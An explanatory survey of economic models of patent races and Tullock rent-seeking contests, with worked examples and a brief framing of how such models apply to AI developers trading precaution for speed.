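# Patent races, Tullock contests and rent dissipation, and what they imply about precaution in AI races

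## Background: why rivals for a prize can spend too much

In economics, a contest is a game in which rivals spend unrecoverable effort trying to win a prize. Firms racing for a patent are in a contest, and so are companies trying to build the most capable AI system. Since the 1960s, economists have studied how much of the prize's value rivals use up in pursuing it. More recently, researchers have used the same tools to model AI development and study how much care rivals give up to be first.

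Suppose two drug firms are looking for the same compound. The first to find it gets a patent worth $100 million and the other gets nothing. Each can run an ordinary research programme for $20 million or a crash programme for $45 million, and either kind will find the compound eventually. Each firm has an even chance of coming first if both run the same kind, but if only one runs a crash programme, that firm has a 90% chance.

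If both firms run ordinary programmes, each has an even chance of winning the $100 million prize and spends $20 million, so its expected profit is $30 million. But either firm could raise its expected profit to $45 million by switching to a crash programme. The rival would then expect to lose $10 million, so it would switch too. With two crash programmes the odds are even again, but each firm's expected profit is only $5 million. Neither would gain by switching back alone. Together they now spend $90 million on a $100 million prize, with the same odds they had when they spent $40 million.

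Real inventors face this situation. Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, observed that several people often make the same invention. Once technical progress makes an invention possible, searchers with similar resources tend to find it at about the same time, so "each searcher must fear that he will be second". The American patent rules he described added to this fear. The first applicant to file almost always got the patent, and had to show only that the invention worked, however badly. A copying process could qualify even if nobody could read the copies. An inventor who delayed filing to improve the invention might therefore lose the patent.

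### Terms and notation

The prize, V, is what the winner gains over a loser, valued at the moment of winning. Effort, x, is what a rival spends to improve its chance of winning, and it is lost whether the rival wins or not. With n rivals, one that has probability p of winning expects a profit of pV − x. The two crash programmes are a Nash equilibrium, which means that no rival gains by changing its own choice alone. Such an equilibrium can be worse for every rival than some other set of choices. Each drug firm would prefer that both ran ordinary programmes, but they cannot get there without an agreement that each can trust the other to keep.

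Economists call the rule that turns rivals' efforts into each one's chance of winning the contest success function. Its most important property is decisiveness, r. The higher r is, the more likely the biggest spender is to win. When r is close to zero, the contest is nearly a lottery in which every rival has the same chance. As r becomes very large, the contest approaches an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder is certain to win and every bidder pays its bid.

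A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now if it has not happened yet. Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives the example of a hazard of 1 per cent a month, which over a year adds up to a probability of about 11 per cent (1 − e^−0.12). The total is less than 12 per cent because the later months count only if the event has not already happened. A firm in a patent race spends money to raise the hazard rate of its own discovery. Some models of AI races also include a hazard rate for disaster. The discount rate, ρ, is the rate at which a gain loses value for each year of delay. At 10 per cent a year, $100 million received in five years is worth about $62 million today, so even a firm with no rivals has a reason to hurry.

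The letters r and V have different meanings in the recent papers. Gan uses r for the discount rate and V for the hazard that a month of delay avoids. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also uses r for the discount rate.

Rivals overspend because of an externality, an effect of one party's choice on others that does not enter that party's own accounts. When the first drug firm moved to a crash programme, it gained $15 million and its rival lost $40 million. The prize had not grown, so the $25 million difference is the extra cost of the crash programme. A private gain that is only a transfer from a rival is called business stealing. Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, a survey of the field, illustrate it with a new heart drug that is only slightly better than those already on sale. Such a drug may capture nearly the whole market while adding little to anyone's health.

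Rent is the difference between what a resource earns and the minimum needed to keep it in use (Schmitz, 2012, *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*). Monopoly profit is the usual example. Rent-seeking is spending to capture a rent rather than to create value. Rent dissipation is the share of the prize that rivals use up in competing for it, which is 90 per cent in the drug example. Drug research is not pure rent-seeking, because it also produces a drug.

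### Three kinds of waste

Contests can waste resources through duplicated work, haste and neglected precaution, and it matters a good deal which of these a given model measures.

The most obvious way rivals spend too much is by duplicating work. If one ordinary programme would have found the compound for $20 million, the second team's work only made the discovery happen sooner. But parallel research is more than duplication when firms try different approaches and most of them fail, because a second attempt raises the chance that anyone succeeds.

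Haste means spending more to finish early than finishing early is worth. The drug firms spent an extra $50 million by choosing crash programmes, which produced the compound sooner. Whether that was wasteful depends on how much patients gained from the time saved, which the firms did not include in their calculations.

To illustrate neglected precaution, suppose each firm could also skip a six-month toxicity study. Skipping it saves money and improves the odds of coming first, and much of the harm, if any occurs, falls on patients. The rivals themselves pay for duplicated work and haste, and a firm that is free to stay out will not enter a race on which it expects to lose money, so in equilibrium their combined spending cannot exceed V on average. That limit does not apply to harm that falls on outsiders, because the rivals do not bear it.

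The classic models measure duplicated work and haste. Models of AI races add precaution, and often a disaster that ruins the racers along with everyone else. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Even then, each lab considers the danger to its own stake but ignores the danger to its rivals' stakes. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

AI executives have described their situation in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh begin with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

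### Chronology

The ideas grew up in separate literatures on monopoly and on innovation before anyone applied them to AI.

- 1954: Arnold Harberger estimated that monopoly cost the United States, through misallocated resources, at most a thirteenth of one per cent of national income, a result that by Schmitz's account shaped the consensus for decades.
- 1967: Gordon Tullock objected, in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, that such estimates omitted what firms spend to obtain monopolies and tariffs; Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*, a short biography, credits him with discovering rent-seeking before it had a name.
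- 1968: Yoram Barzel argued that competition for an innovation can bring it in too early.
- 1974: Anne Krueger supplied the name "rent-seeking" in a study of import licences, which Indian firms could win by building factory capacity that added nothing to output.
- 1975: Richard Posner published *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a working paper of the year before, in which he put figures on Tullock's point by assuming that firms compete for a monopoly until the expected profit is zero.
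- 1979: Glenn Loury modelled a patent race in which each firm makes a single investment in research.
- 1980: Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz related the structure of an industry to the speed of its research.
- 1980: Tullock proposed the contest formula that now carries his name, in which a rival's chance of winning is its effort, raised to the power r, divided by the sum of all efforts so raised.
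- 2013: Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled AI developers who trade safety for speed, with the winner's level of safety setting the risk of disaster, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it.
- 2026: Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues added market structure to that model, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose when to stop advancing, and Gan estimated how much of the labs' speed the contest explains in an illustrative scenario.

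### Barzel and the timing of innovations

Barzel's argument needs no uncertainty about who will win and no contest success function, so it is the simplest illustration of how competition causes haste. It assumes that an innovation has a fixed cost, that demand for it grows each year, and that anyone may introduce it. As Abramowicz explains in *Patent Auctions*, someone who owned the idea outright would keep the money in other investments until the innovation offered a better return. Without an owner, a firm that held out for a profit would find that another had innovated first. Some firm will therefore innovate as soon as the expected receipts just cover the cost, which is earlier than an owner would choose and leaves no profit.

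In *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, Haddock reworks Barzel's numbers as a story about land. Farmers in the East want an empty plot in the West. The resources needed to set up one farm earn 200 a year in the East. In the West they would earn 200 in some year t, 210 the year after, 220 the year after that, and correspondingly less in the years before t. It is best to leave the plot empty until year t. But if whoever settles the land first owns it for good, a farmer will move in year t−1, giving up 10 that year to secure all the later surplus. Another farmer, anticipating this, will move in year t−2 and accept a loss of 20 that year and 10 the next. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, this competition moves settlement back to year t−10, when there is no gain left to compete for, because the surplus from the farm and the ten years of early losses, with interest, are both worth 1,100 in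 year t.

If the yearly advantage rises by any constant amount, settlement comes 1/ρ years too early, however fast the Western return grows. That is ten years at a discount rate of 10 per cent and twenty at 5 per cent. Faster growth makes the prize larger, but it increases the losses in proportion.

Kitch reports that Barzel compared technological opportunities to fisheries, public roads and pools of oil. Under open access, each skipper goes out sooner and fishes harder than an owner of the whole stock would, because another boat can take any fish he leaves to grow. The comparison is imperfect because ideas can't be depleted as fish can, but open access does use up the profit from innovation. Haddock thinks depletion is the lesser problem even in fisheries. The greater loss is the cost of capture, since when the size of the catch is fixed, extra boats and gear serve only to reach the fish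 before somebody else. He contrasts this with a new firm entering a monopolised industry, where buyers gain more than the incumbents lose. In a race for an unowned asset, the losses are resources that nobody gets back.

In a footnote, Barzel suggested granting or auctioning exclusive rights to potential innovations before anyone commits resources to them, as a remedy. The bidders' money would go to the seller rather than into an early start, and the winner could wait for the right date. Kitch thought patents already did much of this, because inventors get them long before a product is ready. His critics replied that the race would move to the stage before the patent. Haddock argued that auctions also have a problem, because nobody can bid for an invention that nobody has imagined yet. He therefore accepted patents of limited length as a compromise. A shorter patent leaves less surplus to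 race for, so innovation happens closer to the right date, but without any patent there would be little reason to search.

Barzel assumed that the innovator captures the full social benefit of the innovation, an assumption he himself called "quite strong". Without it, racing still tends to bring the innovation in too early, but benefits that the innovator cannot collect tend to bring it in too late, and Barzel conceded that the net effect was indeterminate. Abramowicz considers the evidence for uncollected benefits strong enough that delay should normally count as a drawback.

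Duffy (2004), in *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, goes further and treats the race as a good thing, because it limits monopoly rents and leaves more of the innovation's value to consumers. A patent granted earlier also expires earlier, after which anyone may use the invention. This is a good answer for patents because their term is fixed, but it doesn't apply to Haddock's farmer, whose ownership of the land never expires, however early it begins. Barzel's argument shows that open competition can destroy the innovator's rent, but whether society is worse off depends on how much of the innovation's value went to other people.

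### The positions in outline

One line of work, beginning with Loury, holds that firms in a patent race invest more than is best for them as a group and reach the discovery too soon. Contest theorists hold that rivals can use up much or all of a prize's value, depending on how many rivals there are and how strongly effort affects who wins. Followers of Tullock and Posner add the cost of fighting for a monopoly to the cost of the monopoly itself. Other economists, drawing on Kenneth Arrow's arguments, which Bryan and Williams review, reply that inventors collect too little of the value they create, so research can be too slow even when firms are racing. In models that follow Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, AI developers give up safety for a better chance of winning. Fudenberg and Koh find that a disaster that would ruin every firm can also give each firm a reason to stop, provided its rival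 stops too.

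## The case that patent races go too fast

In Barzel's model, innovators can introduce the innovation on any date they choose, so the race goes to whoever will accept the earliest date. Real research is less predictable, and a firm can outspend its rivals and still lose. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled a race for a fixed prize with this uncertainty. He reached much the same conclusion as Barzel by a different argument, finding that competition causes haste.

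### Loury's model

In this model, n identical firms want to make the same discovery. Each firm chooses a sum x and spends it all at the start. This buys a hazard rate, h(x), which stays constant until one of the firms succeeds. A firm with a hazard of 0.5 a year would wait two years on average, and its possible waiting times follow an exponential distribution. Spending more raises the hazard, with diminishing returns beyond some point. The first firm to succeed receives V and the others nothing. Loury described the prize as an income that lasts forever. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985), an Oxford thesis that puts the early models into one notation, instead uses the prize's value on the day of winning, which shortens the algebra.

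Let H stand for the sum of all the firms' hazards. If one firm's luck has no bearing on another's, the chance that nobody has succeeded by time t is e^(−Ht). If the race is still open then, firm i wins in the next short interval dt with probability h(xᵢ)dt, and a prize won at t is worth Ve^(−ρt) at the start. Multiplying these three terms and adding up over all dates gives the firm's expected winnings. After subtracting its outlay, its expected profit is

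V·h(xᵢ)/(ρ + H) − xᵢ

We can write a firm's winnings as V × h(xᵢ)/H × H/(ρ + H). The fraction h(xᵢ)/H is the firm's chance of coming first, and H/(ρ + H) is the share of the prize's value that is left after discounting for the wait. A firm that spends more raises both. But the firms' chances of coming first always add up to one, so any increase in one firm's chance lowers its rivals' chances, and the firms as a group gain only from the shorter wait.

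To find the equilibrium, write a for the combined hazard of a firm's rivals, which the firm takes as given, and h′(x) for the extra hazard that one more dollar buys. The firm keeps spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected winnings:

V·h′(x)·(ρ + a)/(ρ + a + h(x))² = 1

Because the firms are identical, they all spend the same in equilibrium, and a equals (n − 1)h(x). The condition becomes

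V·h′(x)·(ρ + (n − 1)h(x))/(ρ + n·h(x))² = 1

Now suppose the firms could choose their spending together. They would subtract from each dollar's return what it costs the others. One more dollar of effort lowers each rival's expected winnings by V·h(x)·h′(x)/(ρ + n·h(x))², and there are n − 1 rivals. After the subtraction, the term (n − 1)h(x) cancels and leaves

V·h′(x)·ρ/(ρ + n·h(x))² = 1

The racing firms and the cooperating firms therefore solve the same equation, except that the racers have ρ + (n − 1)h(x) where the group has only ρ. This difference is the core of Loury's case. The group hurries only because a delayed prize is worth less, so it would spend almost nothing if the discount rate were close to zero. Each racing firm would still hurry, because its rivals' hazards, (n − 1)h(x), create a risk that one of them wins first.

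Vickers pointed out that the formula for expected profit is the same as that of a producer in an industry where firms choose how much to sell, with V/(ρ + H) in place of the market price. When one firm expands, the price falls for all of them, but the firm counts only the loss on its own sales. This is why oil producers without a cartel pump more than is best for them as a group. Motorists benefit from the lower oil price, but in the simplest form of Loury's race no one receives a corresponding benefit, because the prize is the whole value of the discovery.

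### A worked example

This example uses h(x) = √x, so quadrupling a firm's spending doubles its hazard, with V = 1 and ρ = 0.1 a year. A hazard of h then costs h². With two racing firms, the equilibrium condition is 0.1 + h = 2h(0.1 + 2h)², which gives each a hazard of about 0.35. If the two firms choose their spending jointly, the left side becomes 0.1 and each firm's hazard is exactly 0.20. The table shows these two cases, a lone firm and a three-firm race, with spending and value as fractions of the prize.

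| | Hazard of each firm | Average wait (years) | Total spending | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm alone | 0.30 | 3.3 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| Two firms choosing together | 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Two firms racing | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Three firms racing | 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

If the prize is $100 million, the two racers spend about $25 million between them, when $8 million would have been best. The extra $17 million brings the discovery forward by about 13 months, which raises the expected present value of the prize to the firms from $80 million to $87.5 million. Together, they therefore lose about $9.5 million by spending the extra money. At the equilibrium, 78 cents of every extra dollar that a firm expects to win comes out of its rival's expected winnings.

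Under common control, a second laboratory raises the joint value from 0.66 to 0.72, because diminishing returns make two modest programmes cheaper than one large one. If rivals run the two laboratories, the joint value falls to 0.63, which is less than a single firm would have earned with one laboratory.

### More firms and free entry

The lone firm in the table has a hazard of 0.30, which would rise to 0.35 if a rival entered and fall to 0.32 if a third firm joined. Both changes follow from Loury's algebra. When its rivals speed up, a firm spends more if its own hazard is greater than ρ + a, where a is its rivals' combined hazard, and less if it is smaller. A lone firm has no rivals, so a is zero, and its hazard in the example is well above ρ. With two or more identical firms, a is at least as large as any one firm's hazard, so each further rival makes every firm spend less.

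The total rate of discovery, n·h(x), still rises with n as long as the existing firms do not cut back enough to cancel out the newcomer's effort. The average wait, 1/(n·h(x)), therefore gets shorter. With more rivals, each firm runs a smaller programme, but the discovery comes earlier. In the example, when the third firm joins, the average wait falls from 1.4 years to 1.0 and the joint value falls again.

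Loury also asked how many firms would enter if nothing stopped them. The √x example is a poor guide to this because a laboratory's first dollar is always its most productive, so a newcomer can always start small and make a profit. Entry never ends, although combined spending never rises above half the prize. A single owner of all the laboratories would also want a great many, because small ones are so efficient. Loury's result on entry requires research to have increasing returns at first, so that very small laboratories are inefficient.

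To add this simply, suppose each firm in the example must pay a set-up cost of 0.1 for equipment before its research can begin. Five firms will then enter, and a sixth would expect to lose money. Together the five spend 0.88 of the prize and make the discovery in about nine months on average, and their combined profit is 0.05. A single owner would open one laboratory, wait 3.3 years on average and expect a profit of 0.56. The fifth firm enters because it expects a profit of about 0.01, and it ignores how much its entry reduces the other four firms' profits.

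Competition also causes a smaller loss. A laboratory in this example gets the most hazard for its money at a hazard of about 0.32, but each of the five firms stops at 0.28. Loury called this excess capacity, meaning that competition leaves the industry with too many laboratories, each too small.

### Costs that end with the race

Loury's firms pay for everything at the start. If one of them succeeds the next day, the others have still spent their whole budgets. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, thought this deserved a second look and let firms pay as they go. In their version x is a rate of spending per year, which continues until somebody wins, and each firm also pays a fixed cost F to enter. Its expected profit is

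(V·h(x) − x)/(ρ + H) − F

This reverses one of Loury's best-known results, since each firm now works harder when it has more rivals. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, explained the difference by how a new rival affects a firm's expected costs. In Loury's race, a new rival lowers the firm's chance of winning but leaves its costs unchanged, so the firm cuts back. In Lee and Wilde's race, a new rival also shortens the time for which the firm expects to pay, which makes a high rate of spending less of a burden.

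With the same numbers as before and no entry cost, a lone firm would choose a hazard of 0.23, two racing firms would choose 0.36 each, and three would choose 0.41 each. The two models contradict each other less than they seem to. Vickers warned that they measure different things, a lump sum in one and a yearly rate in the other, and cited Reinganum's observation that a firm's total expected spending may fall even as its rate of spending rises. In this example, the present value of each firm's expected spending falls from 0.158 of the prize with two firms to 0.126 with three, because the average race lasts about ten months instead of nearly 17.

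Lee and Wilde found that two of the four main conclusions they listed from Loury's paper reverse when firms pay as they go. Each firm then invests more, not less, as rivals multiply, and firms run their laboratories too hard instead of keeping them too small. The other two conclusions still hold. For any given number of firms, each invests more than is best for the group, and free entry brings in too many firms. In the pay-as-you-go version of the example, two firms choosing together would take 2.8 years on average and expect a joint profit of 0.64. When they race, they take 1.4 years and expect 0.56.

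Actual research involves both kinds of cost, since a firm can stop paying researchers when a rival wins but can't recover what it spent on a specialised laboratory. Vickers modelled both together, but even after simplifying the model considerably, he could not say whether more firms would lead each one to spend more or less. The case that races go too fast doesn't depend on the answer, because under either kind of cost a firm that speeds up takes expected winnings from the others.

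### Dasgupta and Stiglitz on market structure

Economists had long asked whether concentrated industries do more research than competitive ones. In *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980), Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz argued that this question was badly framed, because the number of firms and the amount of research are both outcomes that depend on demand and the cost of research. An industry may have few firms because research is expensive, so a government cannot infer from a correlation between concentration and research what would happen if it broke up the large firms. The paper does not model a race, since each firm does research to lower its own production costs and there is no single winner.

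*Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980) studies races and separates two kinds of competition that people often confuse. Competition in selling today's product reduces innovation compared with monopoly, while competition in research increases it, possibly beyond the best level for society, and the market may do its research too fast. Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found conditions in which a monopolist would pay to keep its monopoly by getting ahead of possible competitors.

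Their race has the same uncertainty as Loury's, but they treated each firm as too small to notice its own effect on the date of discovery. With free entry, every laboratory then runs at its most efficient size, and Loury's excess capacity disappears. The number of laboratories can still be wrong, but their conclusion about it was less firm than Loury's: by Vickers's account, the market may have more laboratories than a social planner would choose, or fewer. It could have fewer because they let the discovery be worth more to society than to the patent holder. A monopolist charges a high price, so some people who would have benefited go without. A planner who could make the invention freely available would value it more highly and might want more laboratories working on it.

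### Reinganum on effort over time

Firms in these models choose their effort once, but in Jennifer Reinganum's 1982 paper they can change it at any moment during the race. Each firm chooses how fast to build up knowledge and pays a cost that rises with the square of that rate. The chance that a firm has succeeded by the time its knowledge reaches z is 1 − e^(−λz), where λ measures how productive knowledge is. If no firm has succeeded by a final date T, they all give up. Each firm keeps its findings to itself. *Dynamic games of innovation* (Reinganum 1981) covers the case in which findings are available to everyone.

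If the winner's patent is perfect, each firm's effort rises over time, and at every date before the final date T it is higher when there are more rivals. With n rivals and no final date, each firm's effort is 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1) times an upper limit that grows at the discount rate. Two rivals therefore work at two-thirds of the limit, three work at four-fifths, and a very large number work close to it. Reinganum therefore agreed with Lee and Wilde that more rivals raise each firm's effort, and thought their assumption about costs the more realistic one, because a firm would stop work once another firm held the patent. When imitators can share in the reward, extra rivals can instead reduce each firm's effort.

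Vickers objected that Reinganum's model discounts the costs of research but keeps the present value of the prize the same no matter when a firm wins it. In effect the prize grows with time while the costs do not, which is an obvious reason for effort to rise. Reinganum chose this deliberately, so that the only reason to hurry would be the fear that a rival will get there first. Vickers discounted the prize and the costs alike, and found that effort becomes constant as the final date moves further into the future. The solution is then identical to a special case of Lee and Wilde's much simpler model. The rise in effort over time therefore owes more to the discounting than to rivalry, but the finding that more rivals bring more effort holds either way.

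Firms in Reinganum's model could base their effort on how much each had learned so far, but in equilibrium their effort depends only on the date. Doraszelski (2003) traced this to the exponential distribution, which is memoryless. A firm that has worked for five years without success is no closer to the discovery than one that started this morning, so past research gives no firm a lead for its rivals to react to.

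### Assumptions behind the result

In all the models of identical firms that Reinganum (1989) surveys in *The Timing of Innovation*, the first firm to invent takes the whole reward and the others get nothing. The case for slowing that race down depends mostly on three assumptions.

One assumption is that the prize is fixed. In Loury's model every firm knows V in advance, and neither the date of the discovery nor the amount of research changes it. Spending more can therefore only bring the invention sooner, not make it better. If rivalry also improved the product, some of the spending that seems only to buy speed would be paying for quality.

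Losers also get nothing, which makes the gap between first and second as wide as possible. In the √x example, if the loser received 40 per cent of the prize on the day of discovery and the winner 60 per cent, the two firms would choose a hazard of 0.20, the same as if they were cooperating. Doraszelski (2008) also found that, in a more general race, suitable rewards to the participants can always bring investment to the level a planner would choose, whether firms would otherwise invest too much or too little.

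The most important assumption is that the prize, V, equals the discovery's value to society. Loury's welfare comparison counts only the firms' profits. Society may value the discovery at some higher amount, W. The two firms in the example go too fast only if W is less than about 4.5 times V, and with three firms the threshold is about 7.5 times V. In general, the threshold for W/V is (ρ + (n − 1)h(x))/ρ, the ratio of a firm's incentive to hurry to the group's. When W/V is higher, the race delivers the discovery too late for society, even though the firms overspend just as much. Sah and Stiglitz concluded in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* that the market does less research than society would want, and that the amount does not depend on the number of firms.

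Loury's argument, like Barzel's, is therefore strongest as a claim about the rivals. Whether the public would gain from a slower race depends on W, which Loury takes as given.

### Races with a leader

A memoryless race has no leader, since every firm is in the same position until one wins. Vickers conceded that these were not properly models of races, "for in races past efforts do matter". With Christopher Harris, he studied races in which firms take turns, see each other's progress and face no uncertainty. In these races, one firm usually has such a large advantage that it can carry on as if its rival did not exist. The advantage can come from being nearer the finish, valuing the prize more or being better at research. The rival affects the pace only at the start, if at all.

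A small lead can end a patent race if the follower has no way to overtake. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg et al., 1983) gives an example with random discovery in which overtaking is impossible, so a firm that is only slightly ahead can drive its rival out. When the research has several stages, the follower may leapfrog the leader, and competition can continue.

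Vickers also combined stages with uncertainty. In one version, the prize goes to the first firm to get a certain number of stages ahead of its rival. The firms work hard when they are level, and both slow down a lot once one has a lead, though neither stops. In another version, the first firm to complete a given number of stages wins, and effort is greatest when the firms are close together and near the end. Loury's identical firms are always level, so on this evidence his model describes a race at its most intense and probably overstates the haste in an industry where one firm is well ahead.

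Firms that make progress in stages can also hide intermediate discoveries from their rivals. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, modelled firms that find a useful technology partway through a race and must decide whether to disclose it. If the reward for winning is too large, they may keep it secret, which slows innovation across the industry. In Loury's model, by contrast, a bigger prize always brings the discovery forward, because no firm ever knows anything that would help another.

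### Luck that rivals share

Loury and his successors assumed that firms' luck is independent, but firms that follow the same scientific lead are more likely to succeed or fail together. When luck is independent, a firm's chance of winning is its hazard divided by the sum of all the firms' hazards. Vickers allowed for correlated luck by raising every hazard to a power p before dividing, where p is 1 if the firms' luck is independent and grows without limit as their luck becomes identical. The closer the correlation, the more likely the firm with the greatest effort is to win.

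When laboratories' luck is correlated, a second laboratory brings the discovery forward by less, because it tends to succeed only when the first would have succeeded anyway. If the correlation is perfect, the second laboratory does not change the date. Yet the incentive to outspend a rival grows. If two firms have the square-root returns of the earlier example and do not discount the future, together they spend a quarter of the prize when their luck is independent (p = 1) and three-eighths when it is correlated with p = 1.5. Discounting weakens this effect and can reverse it, because correlation delays the expected discovery and so makes the prize worth less today. In every version with free entry that Vickers tried, closer correlation left fewer firms in the race, each doing more research.

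His formula has the same form as the one Tullock proposed for contests in general, with hazards in place of efforts. In the √x example with independent luck, a firm's chance of coming first is the square root of its spending divided by the sum of the square roots of all the firms' spending, which is a Tullock contest with a decisiveness of one half. Baye and Hoppe (2003) studied this correspondence in its own right in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*.

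## The case that contests use up the prize

Tullock designed his contest to model people seeking a political favour, such as an import licence, rather than inventors. The rivals discover nothing. They all spend their money at once, and then one of them wins. The main question is how much of the prize's value they spend trying to win it.

### Tullock's contest

In *Efficient Rent-Seeking* (1980), Tullock gave a rival that spends xᵢ the following chance of winning:

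xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + xₙ^r)

When r is 1, this is a raffle in which every dollar buys one ticket. A contestant that spends twice as much as its only opponent then wins about 67 per cent of the time. It wins 80 per cent of the time when r is 2, and about 59 per cent when r is 0.5.

To find the equilibrium, write S for the sum of the other rivals' efforts, each raised to the power r. A rival that spends x expects a profit of V·x^r/(x^r + S) − x. Setting the return on its last dollar equal to one dollar, as in Loury's model, gives

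V·r·x^(r−1)·S/(x^r + S)² = 1

Identical rivals spend the same amount, so S equals (n − 1)x^r, and the condition simplifies to

x = r(n − 1)V/n²

Together the n rivals spend r(n − 1)V/n. Each wins with probability 1/n, so each expects a profit of V(n − r(n − 1))/n².

In a raffle for $100, two rivals spend $25 each, or $50 in total. Five rivals spend only $16 each, but their total is $80, and each one's expected profit falls from $25 to $4. The table shows the formula's total spending for a $100 prize.

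| | Two rivals | Three rivals | Five rivals | Very many rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 25 | 33 | 40 | 50 |
| r = 1 | 50 | 67 | 80 | 100 |
| r = 1.5 | 75 | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| r = 3 | 150 | 200 | 240 | 300 |

When r is 0.5, even a thousand rivals together spend only about half the value of the prize, because extra money does little to improve anyone's odds. In the raffle, total spending approaches the full value of the prize as more rivals join. In the last two rows, some totals exceed the prize.

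### Why the overspending disappears

The formula gives each rival a profit of at least zero only if r ≤ n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and 1.25 for five. Above that limit, total spending in the formula exceeds V, a possibility Tullock took seriously for years. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* quotes his 1989 remark, "I astonished myself", about the odd results of perfect calculation.

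Baye, Kovenock and De Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, explained the error. With two rivals, a prize of $100 and r = 3, the formula has each rival spend $75 for an even chance of $100, an expected loss of $25. Either could do better by spending nothing. The condition about the last dollar does not rule this out because it compares each outlay only with slightly larger and smaller ones.

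One rival staying out is not an equilibrium either, because the other would cut its spending to almost nothing, and then the first would want to come back. Since no pair of fixed amounts is stable, each rival has to use what economists call a mixed strategy, choosing its spending at random with probabilities that leave the other no way to gain.

Baye and colleagues then proved that, in any equilibrium and for any r, two rivals' expected total spending is at most V, the value of the prize. Each rival can always spend nothing, so its expected profit cannot be negative. The two expected profits add up to V minus expected total spending, so that spending cannot exceed V. The proof requires only that somebody always wins the prize, so it also applies to contests that don't follow Tullock's formula.

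In one of their examples, the prize is $3, r is 3 and the two rivals must bid in whole dollars. In equilibrium, each rival bids nothing with probability 1/7, $1 with probability 3/7 and $2 with probability 3/7. Each of these bids has an expected profit of about 21 cents. Together the rivals spend $2.57 on average, or 86 per cent of the prize, but about 18 per cent of the time both bid $2 and they spend $4 on a $3 prize. If the prize is 80 times the smallest permitted bid, instead of three times, the rivals use up at least 97.5 per cent of it on average. If they can bid any amount, the average rises to 100 per cent.

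With more than two rivals, some may stay out. Suppose five rivals could compete for $100 with r = 1.5, where the formula gives a total of $120. If two of them stay out, the other three spend about $33 each and break even. In another equilibrium, only two rivals compete, and each spends $37.50 and expects a profit of $12.50. A third would lose money by joining them at any level of spending. If all five instead follow the same mixed strategy, each expects zero profit, a result that *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) collects from earlier work. The same contest can therefore use up three-quarters of the prize or all of it, depending on which rivals are expected to take part.

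### The all-pay auction

Suppose two rivals bid for $100 in an all-pay auction, the limit of Tullock's contest as r grows. If one always bid $60, the other would bid $61, so fixed bids cannot last here either. In equilibrium each bids a random amount between zero and $100, with every amount equally likely. A bid of $30 then beats the rival 30 per cent of the time, so it wins $30 on average and costs $30. Every other bid up to $100 also breaks even on average, and neither rival can do better. The average bid is $50, so together they spend $100 on average, the full value of the prize.

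Hillman and Riley (1989) extended this analysis to rivals who value the prize differently, and Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) worked out all the equilibria for any number of bidders. When bidders value the prize equally, adding a third or a tenth doesn't change the expected total, because each one's average bid falls in proportion. Two rivals are therefore enough to use up the prize in the auction, whereas the raffle requires many. Posner's assumption that firms spend a monopoly's entire expected profit on obtaining it thus fits either a very decisive contest or one that anyone can enter.

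Full dissipation also holds only on average. In the two-bidder auction, combined bids exceed the prize half the time and can reach nearly twice its value, even when neither bidder has made a mistake. Laboratory subjects, however, often do overspend on average.

### When rivals keep part of the prize

Rivals spend less when they are unequal in strength. If one values the prize at $100 and the other at $50, formulas in Corchón's survey, *The theory of contests*, imply that they spend $22 and $11 in a raffle, compared with $25 each if both valued it at $100. Spending falls much further in an all-pay auction, where the total averages $37.50 instead of $100. The weaker rival stays out half the time, and the stronger one comes out $50 ahead on average. Rules that more reliably give the prize to the biggest spender therefore use up the most when rivals are evenly matched, but they also make it easier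 for a strong rival to scare off a weak one.

The rules can also be unequal. Suppose two rivals both value the prize at $100, but a dollar from one counts for nine times as much as a dollar from the other. In Corchón's analysis, they still spend equal amounts, but only $9 each, because neither can change the odds much.

The weakest rivals may not take part. If two rivals who each value the prize at $100 are spending $50 between them in a raffle, a third person's first dollar buys about a 2 per cent chance of winning, which is worth only 80 cents to someone who values the prize at $40.

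Having few entrants also limits spending, but the total cost depends on why there are few. Corchón considers people who choose between entering a contest and doing productive work. In a raffle for $100, if each could earn $4 elsewhere, five will enter. Together they spend $80 and give up $20 in earnings, so the contest costs them $100. If each could earn $25 elsewhere, only two enter, and they spend $50 and give up $50, for the same total. With free entry, low spending may just mean that more of the cost is in forgone earnings. Rivals keep some of the prize when something other than outside earnings limits their number, such as a rare skill or a rule about who may apply.

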